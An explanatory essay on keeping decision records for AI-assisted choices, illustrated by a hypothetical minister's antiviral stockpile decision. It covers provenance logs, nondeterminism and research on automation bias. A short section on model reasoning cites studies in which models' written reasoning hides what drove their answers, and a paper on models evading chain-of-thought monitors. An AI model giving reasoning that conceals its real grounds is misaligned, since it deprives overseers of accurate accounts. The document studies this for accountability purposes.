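# Decision records for AI-assisted choices: logging AI inputs, proving their provenance and requiring human reasons

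## What is a decision record for AI advice, and what is it meant to do?

A decision record for AI advice is a file about one decision. It contains a software-generated log of what AI advice the decider used and where that advice came from, and a statement by the responsible person explaining why they decided as they did. Researchers, campaigners and public servants have proposed such records because officials and executives now make decisions after reading AI-drafted text, and the usual paperwork keeps that text without recording how it was produced or why the reader accepted it.

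Suppose a health minister has to decide during a severe influenza season whether to release the national stockpile of an antiviral drug. Releasing it would help hospitals that are running short but leave less in reserve for a second wave. An AI system drafts a two-page briefing from twelve documents. The briefing recommends release, and the minister reads and signs it.

### From the question to the signature

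The advisory pipeline is everything that turns a question into AI advice: the model, its instructions, the documents it receives, the software around it and any human editing. Here the pipeline starts when an official in the minister's department types a request, called the prompt, asking the AI system for a two-page briefing on whether the department should release the stockpile this month.

The wording of a prompt can steer the answer. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines by Helming and Marsh that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published in 2026, gives an example about urban traffic. When an official asks for the best approach to congestion, the chatbot recommends charging drivers. When the official adds that costs for low-income commuters should stay low, it recommends more public transport. Both answers are defensible. In the stockpile case, the official asked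 a yes-or-no question about release, so a partial release may never come up.

The software adds a system prompt, the tool operator's standing instructions to the model, to the official's request. Suppose the system prompt instructs the model to make one clear recommendation and to prefer the department's own documents. Both instructions shape the briefing, and the official has probably never read either. The *prompt extraction* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classes the system prompt as information that a user would not normally see.

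Next the software searches the department's files and gives the model twelve documents, including hospital admission figures, a warehouse inventory with expiry dates and an expert committee's advice from two winters ago. These documents are the retrieved sources, and the technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. NIST's *retrieval-augmented generation* describes a separate retrieval system that finds relevant information and passes it to the model for use in the response. If the search misses a relevant document, the model has to write without it. Governments already use such tools. The UK Cabinet Office's *Assist*, which is for public sector communicators, offers ready-made prompts and lets users turn retrieval on or off, so two colleagues with the same question may get answers that draw on different material.

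Then the model writes the draft. To know which model wrote it, a later reader needs the model version, meaning the exact release, which a product name may not identify. According to Anthropic's documentation, a short name such as claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot for some older Claude models. From the 4.6 generation onwards, each identifier stands for one fixed snapshot. A file that contains only the older kind of short name might not show which snapshot wrote the draft.

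Two officials edit the draft. One corrects an expiry date that the model got wrong. The other shortens a passage on how uncertain the hospital forecast is, because the briefing has to fit on two pages. The minister reads the edited briefing and signs.

An ordinary file would keep the finished briefing and the signature. The prompt, the system prompt, the list of twelve documents, the model version, the first draft and both edits would be lost unless somebody saved them. Hopkins, a British public sector practitioner, draws attention to the edits in an opinion piece, *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*. If staff fix the drafts without recording the changes, the file looks the same as it would if the tool were reliable, and the organisation may struggle to tell whether it is.

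This can happen without anyone in the department hiding anything. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people who build or run a system do not think to record the parts of the process that matter for accountability.

The file lacks provenance, the documented origin and handling of a piece of information. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), an introduction to a family of web standards for provenance, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which a reader can use to judge its quality and reliability. For a sentence in the briefing stating that most of the stock expires in June, the provenance would run from the warehouse inventory, through the search and the model's draft, to the official who corrected the date.

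The file also doesn't show how the evidence led to the outcome. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues that organisations usually keep what went into a decision and what came out of it, but less often record who applied which rule to which material, and with what limits. The stockpile file contains even less than that, because most of what went into the decision is missing too.

### How a reader can go wrong

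The signature does not show whether the minister read the briefing critically, and there is a known risk that people do not. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it misses, instead of checking other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes users who become less vigilant and leave more to a system than it was designed to handle.

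Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on automated decision aids, defines two types of error that automation bias can lead to. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite contradicting information.

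Suppose a laboratory bulletin on the minister's desk reports that the circulating strain has started to resist the drug. If the minister never considers resistance because the briefing leaves it out, that is an omission error. If the briefing states that the drug works well against this strain and the minister releases the stock despite the bulletin, that is a commission error.

A commission error leaves a false sentence that an investigator with the right log can trace to a document, the model or an editor. An omission error leaves no sentence to trace, so to find it the investigator has to know what the briefing could have contained, for instance which documents the search left out and what other information the minister had.

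### The log and the rationale

Software can write the machine-made half of the record while the pipeline runs, so that half doesn't rely on anyone's memory. The other half is the human rationale, in which the person responsible for the decision, not the AI, writes the reasons for it.

The log cannot supply those reasons. It would be identical whether the minister distrusted the hospital forecast and released the drug because two hospital directors had telephoned that morning, or looked only at the recommendation. The model cannot explain the decision either, because it had no access to the minister's thinking and can only produce a plausible case for the outcome. For the same reason, a rationale that an aide generates with the drafting tool and the minister merely signs is another model output and belongs in the log.

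The rationale cannot replace the log either. The minister does not know most of what the log contains, and cannot vouch for a system prompt they never saw or a search they did not run. People also have an interest in how their decisions look afterwards. Brandes points out that a record can contain an answer to every question a reader has and still be false, and that nobody can discover this by reading the record alone. Discovering it requires outside evidence, such as an inspection of the cited items or a second record kept by a party the decider does not control. A machine-made log can be that second record for the minister's rationale, but only to the extent that the minister's department cannot rewrite it.

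Timing matters especially for the human half of the record. A rationale written three weeks after a release might be honest, but, as Brandes notes, a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want the record to exist before anyone acts on the decision. Their subject is AI companies' own choices, such as whether to release a model, but the same reasoning applies to AI-assisted choices. If staff log an objection only after the fact, the record proves that somebody heard it but not that it could have changed anything.

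For the human half of the record, Helming and Marsh ask only for a short note from the official who uses the chatbot. The note says what the chatbot contributed, what the official accepted or treated with scepticism, and whether the official considered other ways to frame the issue. In their worked example, an official drafting a ministerial brief lists the interested groups and the trade-offs from the department's existing material, and sends the list to a manager before opening the chatbot. The manager can then see how the official's view of the problem changed, and ask what changed it. The stockpile file has no such record from before the briefing, so nobody can say whether the minister already leaned towards release.

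### Three jobs

Advocates want decision records to make the decision-maker think, let investigators reconstruct what happened, and justify the decision to courts and the public. Each aim has a precedent much older than language models.

A minister who has to write down why the briefing is convincing may go back and check it. The record's first job rests on that hope, so the minister is its most important reader. Sourcing rules for intelligence reports rest on a similar idea but put the burden on the analyst. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to cite a source wherever a specific judgement depends on it, so that readers can assess the evidence. It also encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. Agencies normally have to keep a record of short-lived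 sources, such as chat transcripts, for at least a year. According to Federal News Network, a standard from December 2024 extended the citation rules to AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems.

Investigators use the record later, often after something has gone wrong, and they want exact and complete data. The precedent for this use is the flight recorder. Aviation introduced flight recorders for larger aircraft in 1958, and modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), which proposes an equivalent for robots. For AI systems, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) says that investigators almost everywhere would be helped by durable logs, provenance, verifiable version information and a preserved record of the conditions in which the system ran. It adds that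 outside investigators often depend on the voluntary cooperation of the company that provides the system. The health department may therefore be unable to produce a full log on its own, because its supplier holds part of the evidence.

Minutes are the ordinary precedent for the third job. People who were not in the room can read them to learn what a body decided and sometimes why. Likewise, a court or newspaper that asks about the stockpile wants the record to include a named person and reasons an outsider can follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that this yields answerability, which is less than accountability, because someone has to explain the decision but "the name is decoration" unless the explanation can lead to a correction or a sanction.

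### Where the jobs pull apart

A single file is unlikely to do all of this equally well. Winfield and colleagues insist that their recorder be passive, with data flowing into it from the robot and nothing flowing back, so that recording does not affect the robot's behaviour. They note that the robot would break this rule if it consulted the recorder to answer a user's question about its actions. A record meant to make a minister think has to interrupt the minister instead, and it fails if the minister would have made the same decision just as quickly without it. The flight recorder model also doesn't settle how long to keep the data. The robot version overwrites its oldest entries when the storage is full, which is sensible if an investigation follows quickly but useless to a court that takes up the stockpile decision two years later.

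Readers also need different amounts of detail. An investigator wants all twelve documents in the versions that the model received, which would overwhelm a member of the public. Cobbe and colleagues stress that a useful account depends on who receives it, and that too much information can conceal as effectively as too little. A fairly good remedy is to show different readers different layers of the same record. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British intelligence community, recommends this for assessments that draw on AI. The main text should stay readable for ministers without technical training, and those with more expertise should be able to request details on the system's performance and limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues would likewise give a supervisor the full record and the public a summary.

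Layers help less with the rationale, because its author knows who may eventually read it. The most useful sentence for the minister's own thinking might be an admission, for example that the forecast looks shaky and the case for release is close, but that admission could be damaging in a hostile courtroom. A minister who expects a judge to read the rationale has good reason to let a lawyer write it, and then the minister no longer has to think through the decision to write it.

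## What should the record contain, and can the advice be reproduced from it?

The record should contain eleven fields that together let an investigator work out how the advisory pipeline produced the advice and what the decision-maker did with it.

### The fields

The model version lets an investigator check whether a known fault affected the advice. If the supplier announces that one release misread dates in tables, the health department can look up every briefing that release drafted. The settings for a run include the maximum length, whether retrieval was on, and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. They can help explain smaller problems, such as a caveat that is missing only because the draft hit its length limit.

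An investigator can see from the system prompt what the tool's operator told the model to do before the official typed anything. In the stockpile case, the prompt explains why the briefing makes a single recommendation. The record needs to include the prompt's full text because the operator can rewrite it at any time without changing the product's name.

The record should include all of the official's prompts, even the abandoned ones. If an official asks five times and files only the fifth answer, nobody can tell from that answer that the official passed over four others. The reason may be innocent, such as typing mistakes in the first four prompts, and the official can then use the full log to prove it.

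For each retrieved source, the record should give the title, version date, retrieval time and a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. An investigator can then tell whether the model received this month's warehouse inventory or last month's, and whether the file on the server today is the one the model received. A hash cannot restore a lost document, so the record should also include a copy. It should also list the documents that the search found but did not pass to the model, because an investigator looking for an omission error has to start with them.

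The sourcing directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has a similar list for citations: the originator, the title, the date and an identifier precise enough to retrieve the source. But it instructs analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources, which works for human analysts because they can usually say which sources they relied on. Nobody can tell from a model's draft which of the twelve documents shaped a sentence, so the log has to list them all.

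Some systems also let the model call tools, such as a calculator, web search or database. If the record contains each request and its result, an investigator can tell whether a wrong stock figure came from the database or from the model's drafting.

The raw output is the AI's draft before anyone edited it. Together with a list of human edits, it shows which of the words the minister read came from the AI and which came from staff. Hopkins, who pointed out that quiet corrections can hide an unreliable tool, wants organisations to use these two fields to log substantive corrections as near misses and to measure how often staff restore missing context, rewrite conclusions or reject the output. A department that did this could find that its drafting tool gets expiry dates wrong in one briefing out of ten, which no single record would show.

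An access log records who opened each file and when. It can show which version the minister opened and whether anyone opened the sources, but a file that was open for twelve minutes may still not have been read.

The last two fields are the alternatives considered and the human rationale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the companion directive on how to write intelligence analysis, is a good guide to both. It directs analysts to assess plausible alternatives, to separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and to name indicators that would change their judgement. A minister's rationale could do the same in a few sentences. The indicators are particularly useful because they later let an investigator check whether new facts should have led the minister to reverse the decision.

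### The stockpile record, filled in

The record below is invented. It assumes that the official first tried a broader prompt than the one that led to the briefing.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the whole antiviral stockpile to hospitals. Signed by the minister on 14 January at 18:52. |
| Model version | Drafting model D, snapshot of 2 October, run on the supplier's servers. |
| Settings | Temperature 0.3, limit of 1,200 words, retrieval on, user memory off. |
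| System prompt | Version 7, full text attached. It tells the model to make one clear recommendation and to prefer the department's own documents. |
| User prompts | 14:05, abandoned: asks what options the department has for the stockpile this winter. 14:20, used: asks for a two-page briefing on whether to release the stockpile this month. Full texts attached. |
| Retrieved sources | Twelve documents, with copies and hashes attached, including hospital admissions (12 January), the warehouse inventory (9 January) and expert committee advice (two winters old). The search found 31 documents and passed on the top 12. A laboratory bulletin on drug resistance (11 January) ranked 17th. |
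| Tools called | One query to the stock database at 14:21. Result: 2.1 million courses of treatment. |
| Raw output | Two drafts attached. The first sets out full release, half release and no release. The second recommends full release. |
| Human edits | Official A, 15:10: corrected the expiry date of most of the stock from June next year to June this year. Official B, 15:45: cut the passage on the uncertainty of the hospital forecast from 90 words to 15. |
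| Who saw what, and when | Official A saw both drafts, and Official B saw only the second. The minister opened the edited briefing at 18:40 and opened none of the sources. A paper copy of the laboratory bulletin had been in the minister's folder since 13 January. |
| Alternatives considered | In the briefing: keep the stock. By the minister: release half. |
| Rationale | Written by the minister at 18:50: "Two hospital directors told me this morning that they will run out within ten days. I gave that more weight than the forecast, which I don't fully trust. I thought about releasing half, but most of the stock expires in June, so keeping it would only help us until then. I would stop the release if admissions fell for two weeks running." |

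An investigator can see from this page that the laboratory bulletin never reached the model, because the search stopped at twelve documents. The rationale does not mention resistance either, so this looks like an omission error, and the investigator knows to examine the twelve-document cut-off. The minister's argument against a half release rests on the expiry date, which Official A had to correct, so the investigator should compare that date with the stored copy of the inventory. The first draft discussed a half release, but the minister never saw that draft and must have thought of the option independently.

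The record doesn't show whether the minister read the bulletin in the folder, so somebody has to ask. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged a mock accident in which volunteer investigators interviewed the injured person and the witnesses and weighed their testimony alongside the robot's logged data. Investigators are likely to use a decision record in the same way, showing it to witnesses when they question them.

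### What the published designs cover

The published designs were developed for other problems, and each covers part of this table. Several deal with how to connect the entries. PROV, the family of web standards that Groth and Moreau introduce, has a fixed vocabulary for the relations between things, activities and the people or organisations responsible. For example, the edited briefing "was derived from" the raw draft, which "was generated by" the drafting run, which "used" the inventory. Software can follow those links in either direction.

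Tracing inputs forwards to the decisions that used them matters more than it may seem. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes recording both the inputs that led to a decision and the decision's later effects on other systems and organisations. If the warehouse discovers in February that its January inventory was wrong, a forward trace finds every other briefing that used it. The paper also proposes that software act on such records during a run, for instance by screening out data past its expiry date. Such a rule might have flagged the committee advice from two winters ago before the model used it.

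Cobbe and colleagues take their idea of "reviewability" from the way administrative law examines human decisions. They treat automated decision-making as a process of organisational and technical steps that starts before any single decision and continues after it. On this view, the stockpile file should at least point to documents showing who chose the drafting tool, who wrote version 7 of the system prompt and who set the search to stop at twelve results. The minister's record need not repeat these details for every briefing, but an investigator who found the bulletin in 17th place would want to see them next.

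In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) offer the most detailed design for language models. Each event in their trail has an identifier, a time, an actor, an event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a field for details, and hashes that expose later changes. Human judgements are recorded as approvals, waivers of normal controls or attestations, each with its own event type. For each judgement, the trail stores the decision's owner, rationale and scope, any conditions, and the supporting documents. They also wrote a small open-source program to show that developers can add such logging to existing tools with little new code.

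In the trail Ojewale and colleagues propose, however, approvals apply to the system. The health department could learn from it that a named manager approved model D for ministerial briefings in November, and on what conditions. The trail has no event type for a minister accepting a particular piece of advice, although the researchers say it should link outputs to decision points where those outputs influence later actions. The approval event already has most of the right fields, so adapting it would take little work.

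A more serious mismatch concerns what to store. Ojewale and colleagues favour metadata over raw text to protect privacy and save space, and their program logs hashes of requests and responses with an optional short preview. That suits a bank chatbot with millions of customers, but it's too little for a minister's decision. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy of the briefing is genuine, but it can't restore a briefing that nobody kept. A ministry makes few decisions this important, so it can store the full text, with tighter access controls for anything personal.

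The intelligence rules focus on what the reader of a finished product needs to know. According to Pangea Research's summary, the December 2024 standard on citing AI requires citations detailed enough for readers to judge what a tool contributed and how far to trust it, since a different model version, prompt or system-level instruction can change the output. The standard also requires a source descriptor, a brief note on the quality or credibility of each source. The example for generative AI in Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* names the platform and quotes the full prompt. A reader can see from that note what the analyst asked, but would also need the model version, settings and system prompt to repeat the run.

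The minister may not need to see the whole record. Most of the people in the British intelligence community whom Hughes and colleagues consulted thought that a finished assessment usually need only state that AI had played a part, because the analyst remains responsible for weighing the tool's limits. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce the technical measures to the model's accuracy and past consistency, and then to a single confidence rating. The researchers worry that too much detail about a tool could lead ministers to give the tool undue weight. In a tabletop exercise they ran with senior officials, those with technical knowledge led the conversation and left others out of parts of it.

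A single rating makes more sense for a model with a measurable error rate, such as one that spots vehicles in satellite images, than for a drafting tool that has never written about this stockpile. The minister could not have learned from any rating that the search had dropped a bulletin on resistance. A line in the briefing naming the most relevant documents left out would have taken perhaps twenty words, and it might have changed the decision.

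### Why a second run may give different words

If the investigator reruns model D on the stored prompts and documents, the new briefing will probably differ from the old one, for several reasons.

One is deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. With the temperature setting at 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should in theory give the same text every time.

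In practice, the same prompt often produces different answers, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports an experiment that ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a large open Qwen model at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The runs produced 80 different texts. The most common appeared 78 times, so the chance that two runs matched word for word was at most about 8%. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 wrote "New York City".

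The variation comes from rounding and from the way servers batch requests. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to such a large number. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and it may split up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can determine which one is chosen, and every later token builds on that choice.

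Thinking Machines Lab found that the results vary because the server processes requests in batches, and the batch depends on how busy the server is. The same batch gives the same results. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this plays no part when a model generates text in the usual way. The wording of the health department's briefing therefore depended partly on how many other people were using the supplier's servers at 14:21 on 14 January, which the department cannot log.

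Engineers can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of the sums, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the first version of this change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 55, and an improved version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, a program for running language models. Only whoever runs the servers can switch it on, and a change of hardware or software version may still alter the numbers. A department that rents its model would have to write this into the contract.

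A re-run may also fail to reproduce the advice because the supplier has since withdrawn the model or updated it without changing its name. Some assistants keep a memory of earlier conversations and add parts of it to new prompts. If the official's assistant has stored since January that the department prefers cautious advice, a re-run from the same account will include that preference, while a re-run from the investigator's account will draw on a different memory or none. Web pages also change or disappear. ODNI requires agencies to keep short-lived sources for at least one year, which would be too short if the stockpile decision reached a court after two. For products whose judgements cover a stated period, agencies must keep the sources for that period or five years, whichever is shorter.

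### What to store, and what a re-run can still show

The record should therefore contain the actual text of the advice, since nobody can count on regenerating it. It should also contain everything the model received, in order. The simplest way to capture this is to save the complete input that the software assembled just before the model started writing, which includes the system prompt, any stored memory, the prompt and the passages from retrieved documents. The record needs the exact passages because retrieval software often gives the model extracts instead of whole documents, and the extract from the inventory may have lacked the column of expiry dates. If the model called tools, the record also needs each result.

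With this input and the same model version, re-runs are still useful if the investigator does many of them and compares their substance, not their wording. If 58 of 60 new briefings recommend full release, the recommendation was typical of that model with that input, and the investigator can concentrate on the input. If none of the 60 recommends it, the original was either a rare output or the result of something missing from the record. A pipeline that recommended full release at least one time in twenty would produce 60 briefings without that recommendation less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so the investigator has good grounds to look for a missing prompt, an unrecorded source or a different model.

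Re-runs can also test which inputs changed the advice. The investigator adds the laboratory bulletin to the twelve documents and runs the model another 60 times. If most of the new briefings advise against release, the minister probably missed a warning because of the search cut-off. If the recommendation stays the same, the missing bulletin probably did not affect the model's advice, although reading it might still have affected the minister's decision. The same method can test the effect of a sentence in the system prompt or of the official's choice between the two prompts.

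All of this requires the same model. A newer version may respond differently to the bulletin, and its answers are evidence only about that version. Departments that use a model with published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can store a copy with the record. Other departments depend on the supplier to keep old versions available.

### Should the record include the model's own reasoning?

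Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In the stockpile case, that reasoning might list the expiry date as the main consideration, followed by the shortage in hospitals. An investigator would be tempted to treat that text as the explanation for the recommendation.

For some machines, a log of internal steps does explain the result. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) discusses Winfield and Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box" in robots. According to the paper, a recording of the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That is reasonable when the program reasons by carrying out explicit steps, because the log then contains those steps. A language model's written reasoning, however, is text generated by the same process as the answer. It can influence the answer,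 but it may omit other factors that also did.

Experiments have found that a model's written reasoning often omits something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. The models often changed their answers to match the hint, and in most of those cases the written reasoning did not mention it. In the stockpile case, a model might similarly recommend release because the system prompt requires one clear recommendation, but write a justification based on expiry dates.

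Other work from 2025 is more favourable. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that written reasoning is more informative when the model cannot solve a task without writing out its steps. Calculating how many days the stock will last may be such a task, so the reasoning could well expose the error. Judging whether to release the drug is less likely to be one, since a model can make a recommendation without writing out any steps.

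The record should include the model's reasoning, filed with the raw output and labelled as text the model wrote. The reasoning can give an investigator leads, for instance if it mentions a half release that the finished briefing leaves out. Some suppliers show users only a summary of the reasoning, which the record should label as a summary. Any claim in the reasoning about what caused the recommendation needs to be tested. If the reasoning names the expiry date as the main consideration, the investigator can move that date back by three years in the stored input and run the model again several times. If the model still recommends release in nearly every run, the date was probably not decisive.

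## Does having to justify a decision reduce uncritical reliance on AI?

Having to justify a decision can reduce uncritical reliance on AI, but not reliably. In a 2026 experiment, students who had to write a reason for every choice accepted far fewer of a language model's bad suggestions than students who only had to choose. Experiments on other kinds of accountability have had mixed results, and some found no effect. The effect seems to depend largely on who will read the reasons and whether the decider knows in advance that someone will ask for them.

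### How often people follow a faulty aid

In the report to NASA that defined omission and commission errors, Skitka also measured how common they are. Eighty students flew simulated flights while watching a map and gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the other instruments contradicted those instructions and the experimenters had told students that the other instruments were always right. Only one student made none of these commission errors, and 23% made all six.

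Blind faith in the aid doesn't explain this, because the students knew that it made mistakes. On average they guessed that it was about 81% reliable, when the true figure was 94%. They also did better with it overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of 100 events, against 83.68 in the group without it. So a decision record that made the minister distrust every briefing would also do harm, because the minister needs to keep the good parts of a briefing as well as reject the bad ones.

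People make similar errors with language models. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

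People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong. Those who consulted it accepted its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised confidence by almost 12 percentage points, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny.

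79.8% somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones that tempt people even without a chatbot, so some who accepted them would have made the same mistake alone. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm it did.

Motivation helps to some extent. In a third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and a minister gets no such immediate feedback, because it may take months to learn whether releasing the stockpile was a mistake.

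Higher stakes make people somewhat more willing to admit doubt, but they don't cancel the effect of AI advice. In the third study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice reduced "I don't know" answers by about 30 percentage points. Raising the stakes increased such answers by about 6 points among people who had the advice, but it had a similar effect on people without it, so the gap between the groups did not close. Higher stakes also reduced the loss of accuracy that came with the advice from about 17 points to 11.

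### What happens when people must answer for their decisions

Requiring written reasons is one form of accountability, which psychologists define as the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. A chapter on accountability in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) breaks it down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Experiments that vary different elements can easily get different results.

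The effect of accountability seems to depend on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested several kinds of accountability in a flight simulation. According to *Check the box!* (2023), automation bias fell when participants were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is encouraging for decision records. But a department that checks only whether each rationale is complete and on time holds the minister accountable only for paperwork, and nothing in this experiment suggests that this would help.

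Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in a modern cockpit and made some of them accountable for their performance. Making them accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

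The second finding comes from an analysis done after the fact, so it can't show that the feeling caused the checking. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The first finding may be because pilots already answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's request adds little. The same could be true of a minister, who already answers to parliament and the press.

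*Check the box!* reports an experiment in which participants used an AI dashboard to shortlist job applicants. Before they started, some received only general information, some a warning that the system could make errors, and some a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who received the warning checked the applicants' data more thoroughly, but those who received the reminder did not. Across the experiment, more checking was associated with better shortlists.

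A reminder of responsibility gives people a reason to worry but nothing specific to check. If that is why the reminder failed, the signature line "I take responsibility for this decision" will do little to improve the stockpile decision. Showing the minister that the search tool read only 12 of the 31 documents it found would probably do more. Research on flight crews is consistent with this. *Check the box!* reports that participants who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it. Adding a second crew member didn't help.

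The clearest evidence against requiring written reasons comes from an experiment without AI. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), 144 people estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. Participants learned from feedback over 250 training rounds. In 20 of those rounds, chosen at random, one group had to explain the estimate they had just made so that another person could arrive at the same number. The better the other person did, the higher the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher.

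The explanations did not change people's accuracy or how they reached their estimates. The only difference was that people were less confident in the rounds where they had to explain themselves. The task favoured memory of past cases, so Hoffmann and colleagues ran another experiment in which people had to weigh up the evidence. Earlier research had led them to expect a benefit there, but they found none.

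These experiments don't show that a rationale can't reduce reliance on AI, because the participants had no advice to rely on. They show only that writing reasons doesn't necessarily make people better at reading evidence. Having to write a rationale might prompt a minister to question the briefing and open the hospital forecast, but the minister could still misjudge the forecast. *Check the box!* cites research in which some people checked the necessary information and followed the incorrect advice anyway.

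### Who reads the reasons, and when the decider knows

Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, offers a possible explanation for these results. They conclude that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and judge how people reached the decision instead of how it turned out.

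In principle, the timing condition is easy to meet. If every AI-assisted decision needs a rationale, the minister knows this before opening the briefing. If the department asks for reasons only when a journalist calls, the minister has already committed to a position, and Lerner and Tetlock found that people in this situation tend to defend what they did. Even a standing rule can come too late if the minister forms an opinion before reading the briefing. For example, the minister may promise hospitals on Monday that help is coming, and the briefing may not arrive until Tuesday.

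A decision record is a weaker safeguard when the decision-maker knows what the audience thinks, because people tend to move towards their audience's view, which is the easiest to defend. A minister usually knows what the prime minister wants, and can write a rationale to match without thinking very hard about the drug. The views of a judge or an inquiry two years later are harder to predict. The department could create some of the same uncertainty now by having an independent reviewer, chosen only after the minister has signed, read a random sample of rationales.

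The log gives the reviewer more information than an ordinary memo would. The reviewer can check the rationale against the log, so the minister can't expect a merely plausible story to pass.

Of these conditions, being judged on process is the one political life meets least well. If a second wave of influenza arrives and the antiviral stockpile is empty, few people will care how well the minister reasoned. There is also some evidence against the condition itself. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, forecasters held accountable for their accuracy were more accurate than those held accountable for their reasoning process. But forecasters make many predictions and learn how they turn out, whereas a minister may decide on a stockpile only once, and a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck. A department could still judge by results across many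 briefings, for instance by counting how often a minister overruled good advice or accepted bad advice.

Accountability for process can also backfire. Hoffmann and colleagues cite studies in which people who had to justify their reasoning used more information but also paid more attention to irrelevant information. A rationale form with fifteen boxes could easily encourage the same mistake.

### Written reasons for accepting or rejecting AI suggestions

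*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) comes closest to testing the part of a decision record that requires human reasons. Students in a data science course at a US university had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it, four of them sound and four flawed by design. One flawed suggestion brought in a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an invalid conclusion from the possible results, and one proposed a structure that doesn't suit a research proposal.

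The main comparison involved 129 students. Some only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down why.

| Suggestions accepted | Choice only | Choice and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |
| Sound | 81% | 86% |

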